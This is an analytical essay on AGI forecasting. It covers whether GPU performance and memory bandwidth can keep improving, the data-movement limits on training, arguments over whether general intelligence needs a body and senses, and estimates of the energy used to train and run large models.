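Multiplying many probabilities tends to produce a small number whatever the subject. Ten probabilities of 80% multiply to about 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this but reply that the method is sound if each step is necessary and the probabilities are conditional. For instance, they say they assume that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does.

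They probably did not go far enough. The third and fifth events both depend on how much computation AGI needs. If AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run, the requirement is probably at the low end of their range, and the world needs far fewer chips and power stations. They say manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. A 46% chance of sufficient production therefore looks low once we assume that AGI costs less than $25 an hour.

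The 16% for running cost is the lowest figure in the table. It combines the high brain estimate with a forecast that hardware will improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years. A reader who prefers Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would expect to pay about a cent an hour for electricity and might treat that step as nearly certain, which raises the overall probability to 2.5%. Treating robots and the supply of chips and power as certain too raises it to 9%. The remaining doubt comes from algorithms, learning speed, politics and bad luck. Many of these would only delay AGI, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect substantially higher odds after 2043.

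## Whether chips can keep improving

Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum for computing, but engineers may not be able to get much closer to that minimum. Dettmers argues that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most AI, have already had their last big improvement. Measurements support his argument on memory, which has barely become faster for its price, but contradict his claim that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018.

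### Dettmers's case

Dettmers writes that any useful computation has to bring distant pieces of information together and then combine them. Smaller transistors make combining information much more efficient, but they help less with moving it. His example is the cache, a small memory on the processor. The level 1 cache is beside the arithmetic circuits and is fast. Levels 2 and 3 use the same technology but hold more, so they are farther away and take longer to read.

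His square law for moving data does hold for the delay in a plain wire, because doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and the charge it must take up. Designers break up long wires with amplifiers, which makes the delay grow roughly in proportion to length but uses extra energy. The penalty for distance is therefore real, but it often grows more slowly than the square of the distance.

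According to Dettmers, memory now fills almost all of a chip's area, and adding more arithmetic circuits would achieve little. He thinks that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

He then turns to the history of GPUs. After performance per cost peaked around 2018, he says, the gains came from features that designers can add only once:

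- 16-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones
- Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time
- high-bandwidth memory, which has a much wider connection to the processor
- the Tensor Memory Accelerator, which moves data while the arithmetic continues
- 8-bit numbers, and then 4-bit numbers

Shorter numbers take up less memory, and halving their length usually doubles a chip's speed. Only two halvings remain between four bits and one. Dettmers, who has done research on low-precision number formats, thinks four bits is the practical limit and that any further change would trade speed against memory.

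That leaves better high-bandwidth memory, cheaper packaging and better organised racks of chips. He expects the rack-level gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 he said scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left, because improvements in chips were no longer offsetting the rising cost of better models.

The dates don't quite fit this history. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) records that NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, introduced 16-bit hardware and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017. Half the features on the list came before the supposed peak, so one-off features were already driving progress when, by Dettmers's account, GPUs were still improving. His forecast depends on designers failing to find another such feature, and he offers no physical argument that they will fail.

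### The cost of fetching a model's weights

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory and use them in multiplications. For example, a model might have 70 billion weights of one byte each and run on a chip that each second can read 3.5 trillion bytes and do 10¹⁵ operations.

Reading the weights takes 70 billion / 3.5 trillion seconds, or 20 milliseconds. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic takes 140 billion / 10¹⁵ seconds, or 0.14 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

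Reading the weights also takes far more energy than multiplying them. If reading a byte takes 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an operation takes half a picojoule, reading the weights uses 2.8 joules and multiplying them uses 0.07.

Serving many people at once helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for every request. In the table below, the chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time.

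| Requests processed together | Reading time | Arithmetic time | Share of peak speed | Tokens per second, all requests | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 0.14 ms | 0.7% | 50 | 2.9 J |
| 10 | 20 ms | 1.4 ms | 7% | 500 | 0.35 J |
| 140 | 20 ms | 20 ms | 98% | 7,000 | 0.09 J |
| 1,000 | 20 ms | 140 ms | 100% | 7,100 | 0.07 J |

Beyond about 140 requests, the chip produces hardly any more tokens and each user waits longer. The proportions are realistic. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts small batches at one or two operations per byte, on chips built for 200 to 300.

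Batching has a limit, though. Each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which the chip must read separately, so long conversations bring the memory problem back. Dettmers calls moving these caches efficiently one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure.

Data movement limits training less, because training processes millions of tokens together. Multiplying two square grids of numbers, each with d rows, takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory transfers, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. The chip does about 667 operations for each number it moves when the grids have 1,000 rows, but about 67 when they have 100. How much data movement limits a chip therefore depends heavily on how programmers arrange the work.

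### Measured improvement

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each property. For the most powerful GPU of each year, they found:

| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 68.7% | 1.3 years |
| Memory size | 29.8% | 2.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth (data read or written per second) | 29.6% | 2.7 years |
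| Launch price | 22.7% | 3.4 years |
| Rated power | 8.6% | 8.5 years |

Chips' arithmetic speed has improved faster than their memory, as Dettmers says, and the difference is larger after adjusting for price. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 5.6% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 13 years. Bandwidth per dollar matters more than peak speed to someone running a model with few requests at a time, and its slow growth is the best evidence for Dettmers's view.

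However, a single trend line from 2007 to 2025 cannot show a peak in 2018. Epoch AI's comparison of the AI chips that customers bought from 2023 to 2025 is a more direct test. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (plausible range 36% to 66%). It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Blackwell's GB300, on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 but delivers 200 times the performance, or 37 times the performance per dollar.

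Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers, so a chip doesn't score higher by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This removes most of the benefit of shorter numbers, but perhaps not all. Halving the length usually doubles the speed, but the B300, the GPU in the GB300, is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 is 2.3 times as cost-effective as the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2022. If those figures are based on the GB300's 4-bit speed, it would be only about 1.5 times as cost-effective at 8 bits.

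Prices also reflect profit margins. Google's TPU v6e appears almost six times as cost-effective as the H100, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays to have the chip made, while the H100's price includes NVIDIA's margin. Performance per dollar could jump without any technical progress if NVIDIA cut its prices. All these figures also use peak speeds from specification sheets, which are a poor guide to performance on workloads limited by memory.

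Measuring energy efficiency avoids the problem of margins. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the H100 at 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a 2026 overview, still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. The newest chips have improved more slowly when compared at the same number length. The B300 is rated at 1,100 watts and does 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits, so about half that at 16 bits, or 2.0 × 10¹² operations per joule. That is only 45% better than the H100 after three years, or 13% a year. At 4 bits, the B300 reaches 12.7 × 10¹² operations per joule. Most of the recent gain in energy efficiency therefore comes from shorter numbers, as Dettmers claims, and Del Sozzo and colleagues agree that such gains cannot plausibly continue.

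NVIDIA claims a far larger gain, with racks of GB300 chips delivering up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of its previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. This is a vendor's best case, for services that must respond quickly and so can't wait to collect many requests. The chip's specifications account for only a small part of the gain, and the rest would have to come from software, memory and the connections within the rack, where Dettmers also expects gains for another year or two.

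Conventional transistors can probably still become much more energy efficient. Epoch AI estimates that a further 200-fold gain is possible, a figure Davidson and colleagues adopt. That would allow about 16 more years of progress at 40% a year, or more than 40 years at 13%. Chips could therefore improve slowly for a long time while remaining far from any physical limit.

### Unused capacity

The computer scientist Dan Fu replied to Dettmers within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that state-of-the-art training runs often reach only about 20% utilisation, and inference often only single digits. He adds that existing models are a poor guide to what current hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips and smaller clusters. Fu expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to improve performance another tenfold. He is a vice-president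 at Together AI, which sells AI computing and so benefits if customers believe that today's chips can do much more.

Fu's figures show that a halt in chip design wouldn't immediately halt progress. But higher utilisation is also a one-time gain. Raising it from 20% to 40% would double the useful computation, and raising it to 100%, which nobody achieves, would multiply it by five. Epoch AI estimated that the computation in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, the doubling would equal about half a year of growth, and the fivefold increase about one year. Fu also counts on training with 4-bit numbers, which is already on Dettmers's list.

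The low figure for inference partly supports Dettmers. In the worked example, a chip serving ten requests uses 7% of its peak speed because memory can't deliver the weights any faster. Better software can gather more requests or reduce the data each one needs, but it can't use the idle circuits until the data arrive.

Fu's point about older hardware is stronger. Dettmers described the gains from scaling in 2025 as unimpressive, but if that year's models were trained on older chips, their results don't show what newer clusters can do. This answers one piece of Dettmers's evidence, though it leaves open whether the chips after Blackwell will be much better.

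The two men debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), and they agreed on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both recommend AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, for everyday work. Fu said agents had become useful even for writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip moves data and calculates. If that is right, AI may itself help raise chip utilisation.

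### The communication limit on training

A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a three-month run could become with the technology of the time. Utilisation starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP, and a run above about 10³¹ FLOP is impossible with any number of chips. In Epoch AI's summary, the two thresholds are 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

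Utilisation falls as chips are added because each one gets a smaller piece of the work. Small matrices need more memory transfers per operation, so moving data eventually takes longer than the arithmetic. The H100 reaches this point at a smaller run size than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic sped up more than its memory and network connections did.

The upper threshold comes from latency, the delay before a message arrives. Epoch AI's simplified calculation runs as follows:

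1. Training proceeds in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text and adjusts its weights, and the next step can't start until this one ends.
2. A model with 120 layers and two multiplications per layer needs 480 exchanges between chips per step, counting one pass forward through the model and one back. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.
3. Three months therefore allow at most 1.8 billion steps.
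4. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can process 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
5. A standard rule calls for 20 training tokens per weight, so the model can have about 370 trillion weights.
6. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, which gives 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, or roughly 2 × 10³¹ with Epoch AI's rounding.

Buying more chips doesn't help, because training steps have to run one after another. Developers could process more text in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns less and less from the extra text. Epoch AI found that under a more optimistic estimate of how batches can grow, the decline starts at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Models with fewer but wider layers would also need fewer exchanges. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better network hardware could raise the limit by at most a factor of 100, and Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more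 slowly than any other relevant hardware property since 2017.

The largest known run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI expected growth at the historical rate to reach the lower threshold in about three years, but its figures imply nearly four, or 2028. That is close to the end of Dettmers's window, and the analysis gives his point about data movement a firm quantitative basis. But it predicts a gradual loss of efficiency in very large runs for 2028, and the hard limit is a thousand times higher than the lower threshold. Both limits apply to a single training run, so they don't restrict better algorithms or the number of copies of a finished model that a company can run. Data could become scarce at a similar scale. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the data available by 2030 would allow runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

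### The forecast in 2026

Dettmers's two-year forecast runs to December 2027, so nobody can fully judge it yet. Hardware progress showed no sign of stopping in the first year. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that NVIDIA had begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Wing VC says that low-precision speed rose at least 56-fold from the A100 of 2020 to Rubin, and memory bandwidth 11-fold. Even bandwidth, the slower of the two to improve, has therefore grown substantially in about six years. Rubin's performance per dollar will be a better test of his claim than any Blackwell figure, because Blackwell was already on sale when he wrote.

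Google's chips also improved. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful than in the previous quarter, as production shifted to newer models.

Peak speed could still be a misleading measure if memory were the real constraint. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth from selling more chips, but the difference between them suggests that recent designs have eased the memory problem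 for running agents.

Dettmers also suggested that AI progress itself might be reaching a plateau. So far, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, does not support that idea. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, at 164. If the index rose evenly over those 13 months, about 11 of the 16 points came after the essay. By November 2026, newer versions of both models held the top places, but Epoch AI had changed its method by then, so the scores may not be directly comparable. High scores are also a limited guide to how well models do real work. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

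None of this shows that chips are improving. A model can score higher because its developer bought more chips, found a better algorithm or let the model compute for longer before answering. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A steady rise in the index alongside exponential spending fits Dettmers's rule that linear progress takes exponential resources. But the rule is hard to test this way, because nobody knows whether each point on the index represents an equal gain in usefulness.

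Dettmers himself gives a reason to expect progress without scaling. He says two smaller companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, reached frontier performance with modest resources, and concludes that expensive hardware could become a liability. If better methods can replace that much hardware, the end of scaling would hurt the owners of large data centres more than it would hurt AI research.

He may also have been wrong about timing before. According to a participant in an online discussion, he made a similar forecast some years before the essay, saying that computing would hit hard physical limits "within a couple of years", that a further hundredfold gain was realistic, and that machines would remain far short of human processing power. Chips have kept improving since then. The hundredfold ceiling is harder to check because the forecast doesn't specify whether it means speed, cost or something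 else. The comparison with people depends on how much computation a brain does. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is right, a single modern chip is already in that range.

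## Whether general intelligence needs a body and senses

The perception argument assumes that general intelligence includes perceiving space and acting in it, and better chips can't settle whether that is true. People who say that AGI needs a body may mean any of three things:

- A system can't learn certain concepts, including some that mental work depends on, without sensing and acting.
- A system can't show that it is generally intelligent without succeeding in the physical world.
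- A body and senses are useful but not essential, for example because they supply good training data.

Only the claim about learning implies that a system without a body would fail even at desk work.

### Who makes which claim

The claim about learning has a long history in philosophy. Electronic Book Review's *Embodied AI* lists Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Hubert Dreyfus and Andy Clark among thinkers who hold that pure computation lacks the physical grounding of human thought. Margaret Boden was more open to the idea that machines could acquire this grounding.

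In *A Call for Embodied AI* (2024), Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl apply the claim to language models, arguing that only agents that live in a world and learn by interacting with it gain true understanding. Their main experimental evidence is a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which one kitten controlled a carousel while another could only watch. Both saw the same things, but only the active kitten developed normal vision. Since both kittens had bodies, the study compares acting with watching. It also concerns sight in young animals, so it supports a claim about abstract thought only by analogy.

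Paolo and colleagues define embodiment broadly, as anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from it, including a router in a telephone network. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than chatbots, because those systems learn from how users react. By this standard, a program that kept learning from the results of its own actions on a computer might qualify, so their argument supports interactive learning more than it supports building robots.

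Tan and Jaiswal argue that AGI needs a body both to learn and to demonstrate its intelligence. They say a sentence gives only one interpretation of a scene. For example, "a room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess, though messiness is a matter of degree and opinion. They add that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that shade. But the person giving the explanation doesn't need to have eaten one. Most people know that some mushrooms are poisonous without having tried any, and a language model can learn from other people's experience in the same way.

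Because there is no agreed test for AGI, they predict that most discerning researchers will remain unconvinced that it has been achieved until a robot has coped with live, uncontrolled situations over a long period. Such a trial would be hard to pass by memorising test questions. But this is a prediction about researchers' opinions, and a system could have general intelligence long before it convinced anyone.

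Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that a true AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. This requirement follows from his definition of AGI. The forum essay *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* also argues from a definition, requiring a machine to be at least as good as a human in every respect. Separately, Spiegel argues that language models learn rules about symbols instead of gaining an understanding of the world.

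In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls spatial intelligence the scaffolding of human cognition and says it drives reasoning even on abstract topics. Yet she expects models to learn much of it from images and video, which doesn't require a body. She gives the example of Eratosthenes, who calculated the Earth's circumference from a shadow in Alexandria at the moment when the Sun cast none in Syene. The shadow's angle was about 7 degrees, or 1/51 of a circle, so the circumference is about 51 times the distance between the cities. Li says text alone can't capture such reasoning, but the calculation can be stated in a sentence. It is less clear whether someone without spatial experience could have thought of it.

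Neuroscience offers Li some support. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes human thinking as a kind of navigation through abstract concepts, using brain structures that first evolved to control movement. Memory champions, for example, remember long lists by placing the items along an imagined walk. This helps explain how people came to reason, but a machine with a different history might reason differently.

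### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at board games and reasoning tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. The brain handles perception and movement unconsciously, so they feel effortless, but nobody can write down their rules for a programmer. Arithmetic and chess feel harder to people but are easier to program because their rules are explicit.

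In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun says that older science fiction tested a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral, a task that is hard for people but easy for computers. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his view that no machine can yet do what a house cat does.

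The paradox has exceptions. LeCun recalls that neural networks took over speech recognition on phones within 18 months of the first successful papers, and spread through image recognition within months in 2013. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, yet machines became good at it years before they could write a decent essay. Machine learning also weakens the explanation for the paradox, because engineers no longer have to write down the rules. They need examples instead, and people have written down far more of their reasoning than of their muscle movements. The remaining difficulty is partly a shortage of data, which could ease.

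### LeCun's data argument

LeCun thinks language models learn from the wrong kind of data. Tan and Jaiswal note that his papers on world models barely mention embodiment, and his argument is mainly about the senses. In slides for a lecture in April 2026, LeCun (2026) compares a child with a language model:

1. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, or 57.6 million seconds.
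2. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying about 1 byte a second, so they deliver 2 megabytes a second.
3. The child therefore receives about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes through its eyes.
4. A large language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need 400,000 years to read that much.

The child has taken in less than 30% more data than the language model was trained on. In an earlier version of the comparison, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the child had taken in more than fifty times as much.

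| | Earlier version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Data through the optic nerves | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Child's total by age four | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Model's training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's total divided by model's | 58 | 1.3 |

Most of the change comes from LeCun's lower estimate for the nerves, and the rest from a larger body of text. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one optic nerve at 100 megabits a second or less, assuming that each fibre sends 50 signals a second under strong stimuli and that each signal carries 2 bits. For two eyes that is at most 25 megabytes a second, close to LeCun's earlier figure. His newer figure corresponds to four signals a second per fibre. The result of the comparison therefore depends on how active the nerves are in ordinary life.

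A more serious problem is that bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. By LeCun's method, an hour of looking at a blank wall supplies 7.2 gigabytes. He replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, according to a set of notes by Le (2025), *Model Distillation*. In self-supervised learning, a model predicts a hidden part of the data from the rest, which works only if the parts are related. Random noise has no redundancy, so a model can't learn anything from it. Video's redundancy is a good reason to train on it, but the byte count is still not a fair measure because it gives a blank wall the same value as a busy playground.

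Zheng and Meister measure how much information people use when they act. A fast typist produces ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. A champion who memorises a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds takes in 226 bits, or about 18 bits a second. Most of their examples fall between 5 and 50 bits a second, although the senses gather about a billion.

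If a child takes in 10 bits a second, they have taken in 72 megabytes by age four. LeCun's 2 × 10¹³ words of training text contain 12.5 terabytes, assuming five characters a word and 1 bit a character. By this estimate, the language model has received about 170,000 times as much information as the child.

This comparison isn't reliable either. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. Hitting the same key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count, even though controlling the fingers takes information too. Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning adds very little. Kittens raised among vertical stripes saw lines within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180, and adapting to that takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this is only one property of a scene, and a child also has to learn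 how thousands of objects look and move. The two estimates of a child's visual data differ by a factor of 1.6 million, and nobody knows where the useful amount lies between them.

People born blind provide a more direct test, because they receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation and still learn to speak and reason. Nicholas Saunderson, blind from infancy, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. These cases show that general intelligence doesn't require sight, but they don't settle whether it requires a body, because blind people still hear, touch and move.

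Children also learn language from far fewer words than language models do. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates, on generous assumptions, that a child hears at most 105 million words by age four. LeCun's figure for a language model's training text is 190,000 times as high. Sight can't fully explain the difference, since blind children learn to talk too. The brain's inborn structure and way of learning probably matter a great deal.

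LeCun's slides suggest that the amount of visual data isn't the obstacle, since they equate a child's 16,000 hours with 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube. In *Worldbuilding with Spatial Intelligence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly considers good data about the physical world scarce, but he also estimates that about a million hours of video are uploaded to YouTube each day. A developer could easily give a model more video than any child has seen. LeCun's case therefore depends less on the amount of data than on finding a way to learn from it.

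### World models

He proposes a world model. According to Brown University's (2026) report of his lecture, such a model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. A robot can use these predictions to plan. Suppose a cup is 30 centimetres from the edge of a table and the robot has to bring it within 10 centimetres of the edge. The robot considers pushing it 10, 20 or 40 centimetres, and the model predicts that the cup will end up 20 centimetres from the edge, 10 centimetres from the edge or on the floor, respectively. The robot can then choose the 20-centimetre push without risking the cup by physically trying each option.

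LeCun says a pure language model produces one token after another instead of planning by searching for the best result. He accepts that some newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, but considers this a primitive kind of search. He wants machines to search through abstract descriptions of the world instead of strings of words.

Predicting video is harder than predicting text. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The 336-pixel image described earlier has 338,688 colour values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 800,000 digits, so no model can list a probability for every image. A model that instead makes a single best guess tends to produce a blur. If a ball might roll left or right, the image with the smallest average error shows a faint ball on both sides.

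LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each scene into a shorter description, and another part of the system predicts the description of the next scene. The description can omit unpredictable details, such as the path of every droplet when a bottle smashes. Training has to prevent "collapse", in which the encoder gives every scene the same description, making the predictions always correct but useless.

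Listing every possible image is difficult, but a model can predict pixels without doing so. Diffusion models, for example, learn to remove noise from a picture step by step and can produce a single sharp, plausible image. LeCun's better argument against predicting pixels is that learning unpredictable details wastes effort.

Li agrees that language models need a world model, but she wants one whose output people can see and explore, whereas LeCun's approach avoids generating scenes during training. Her model must generate consistent scenes, accept many types of input and predict the effects of actions. She thinks today's models make even simple spatial tasks, such as counting the chairs in a short video, needlessly hard by cutting everything into one- or two-dimensional sequences.

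LeCun and Li both run companies that depend on these ideas. The Next Web reports that LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion and that, according to him, its video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. That would show that they have learned some physics, but detecting an impossible event is easier than planning. Li's company, World Labs, publicly released its world model, Marble, in November 2025, according to its *Research & Insights*. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, July 2026) discusses the company's purchase of SceniX and the use of simulation to train robots. A convincing virtual room is useful for such training, but it doesn't show that the model reasons better about anything else.

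### The case that text and images are enough

The opposing view is that text and pictures already contain enough spatial structure. People constantly write about routes, rooms and accidents, and a model can better predict the next word in these descriptions if it keeps track of where things are. Spiegel's essay in The Gradient describes some of the best evidence for this view in order to dispute it. Researchers trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and could then work out the board position from the numbers inside the model.

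Spiegel replies that a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, while a description of a kitchen leaves out most of the kitchen. He adds that the model relied partly on shortcuts that fail in some games, such as assuming that a square is empty if its name doesn't appear before a certain other move. A language model might likewise reject "The fridge is in the apple" because it has learned which words go together, without any idea of size.

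Such shortcuts need much more memory as the number of objects grows. 10,000 objects form about 100 million ordered pairs, and storing a separate rule for each pair would take far more memory than storing 10,000 approximate sizes. Spiegel argues that training favours whatever is easiest to learn, but sometimes that will be a simple model of the world. His point about missing information is stronger, because few people write down how hard to grip a wet glass and a photograph doesn't show it.

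Text also contains knowledge that is hard to get from raw sensation. A student or a language model can read Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism in a minute. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to those equations. He sees nothing comparable to that process in current deep learning.

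Better experiments could distinguish between these views. If a model trained only on text and still images matched people on spatial problems with invented objects and unfamiliar layouts, which it couldn't solve by repeating stock phrases, that would be strong evidence against the need for a body. If researchers could also alter the model's internal map and see its answers change to match, they would know that the model was using the map.

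To test whether acting is necessary, researchers could repeat the carousel experiment with two identical models. One would choose its actions in a simulated world, and the other would only watch the resulting video. If the watching model never learned certain concepts, however much extra video it received, that would be good evidence that learning them requires action. If it did learn them from more video, acting would be merely a faster way to learn. To test LeCun's proposal, researchers could train a JEPA model and a pixel-predicting model on the same video with the same amount of computation, then compare how well they plan in unfamiliar scenes.

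## Measured energy of training and running models

Outsiders can estimate fairly well how much electricity it takes to train a model, because that depends mostly on the number of operations and the type of chip. The electricity used to run a trained model varies by a factor of thousands, from a short chat reply to a task that takes an AI agent half an hour.

### Energy for a training run

The largest training run that Epoch AI has identified is Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a utilisation of 40% and a power draw of 1.4 kilowatts including cooling:

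1. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
2. The run needs 5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or 347 million chip-hours.
3. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is about 490 gigawatt-hours.

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would draw 140 megawatts for 145 days. At 20% utilisation, the run would use about 970 gigawatt-hours, or somewhat less if the chips draw less power while waiting for data.

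Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours. The estimate starts from 246 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, each rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies the rated power by 2.03 for other equipment such as network switches, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training draw about three-quarters of their maximum power. The result is about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.4 in the example, so most of the difference in total energy comes from the number of chip-hours.

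Doing 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million chip-hours implies a utilisation of 56%, which is high for 16-bit arithmetic. xAI may have used lower-precision arithmetic for part of the run, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. Epoch AI warns that both are based largely on vague public statements by xAI.

Racks of newer chips draw far more power. An average rack drew about 8.2 kilowatts in 2020, according to TweakTown's *AI servers of the future*, while NVIDIA's GB200 rack, with 72 Blackwell GPUs, draws 132 kilowatts. The Los Angeles Times gives about 150 kilowatts for racks of this size. NVIDIA says its newer 72-GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. The trade site Hashrate Index lists that rack at 190 or 230 kilowatts, depending on the power setting, but NVIDIA publishes no figure, and Spheron, a cloud provider, traces both numbers to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. Experts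 quoted by the Los Angeles Times expect Rubin racks to need about 300 kilowatts eventually.

The table below repeats the calculation for these racks, again at 40% utilisation and with 20% added for cooling and power conversion. The Blackwell speeds are for the B300 chip and come from the specifications that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected.

| Hardware | Length of numbers | Rack power | Energy for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
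|---|---|---|---|
| Chip in the worked example | 16 bits | – | 490 GWh |
| 72 Blackwell GPUs | 16 bits | 150 kW | 390 GWh |
| 72 Blackwell GPUs | 8 bits | 150 kW | 190 GWh |
| 72 Blackwell GPUs | 4 bits | 150 kW | 62 GWh |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 4 bits | 230 kW | 38 GWh |

A Rubin rack could in principle do the run in the worked example with a thirteenth of the energy, but most of the saving comes from using numbers with fewer bits. When both generations use 4-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.6 times as efficient as Blackwell. A run that needs more bits for some of its calculations would use more than 38 gigawatt-hours.

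### Training compared with a human upbringing

A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. The 490 gigawatt-hours in the worked example would power 140,000 brains for that long, and the energy Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would power 89,000.

This comparison makes the brain look better than it should, because raising a person produces only one person, while a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to the Epoch AI overview *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Divided among a billion users, 490 gigawatt-hours is about half a kilowatt-hour each, which is what a brain uses in a day.

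The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth. Nobody knows how to count that energy fairly, but the brains of one million people use 175 gigawatt-hours a year. In three years they would use more energy than the training run, and human evolution took far longer.

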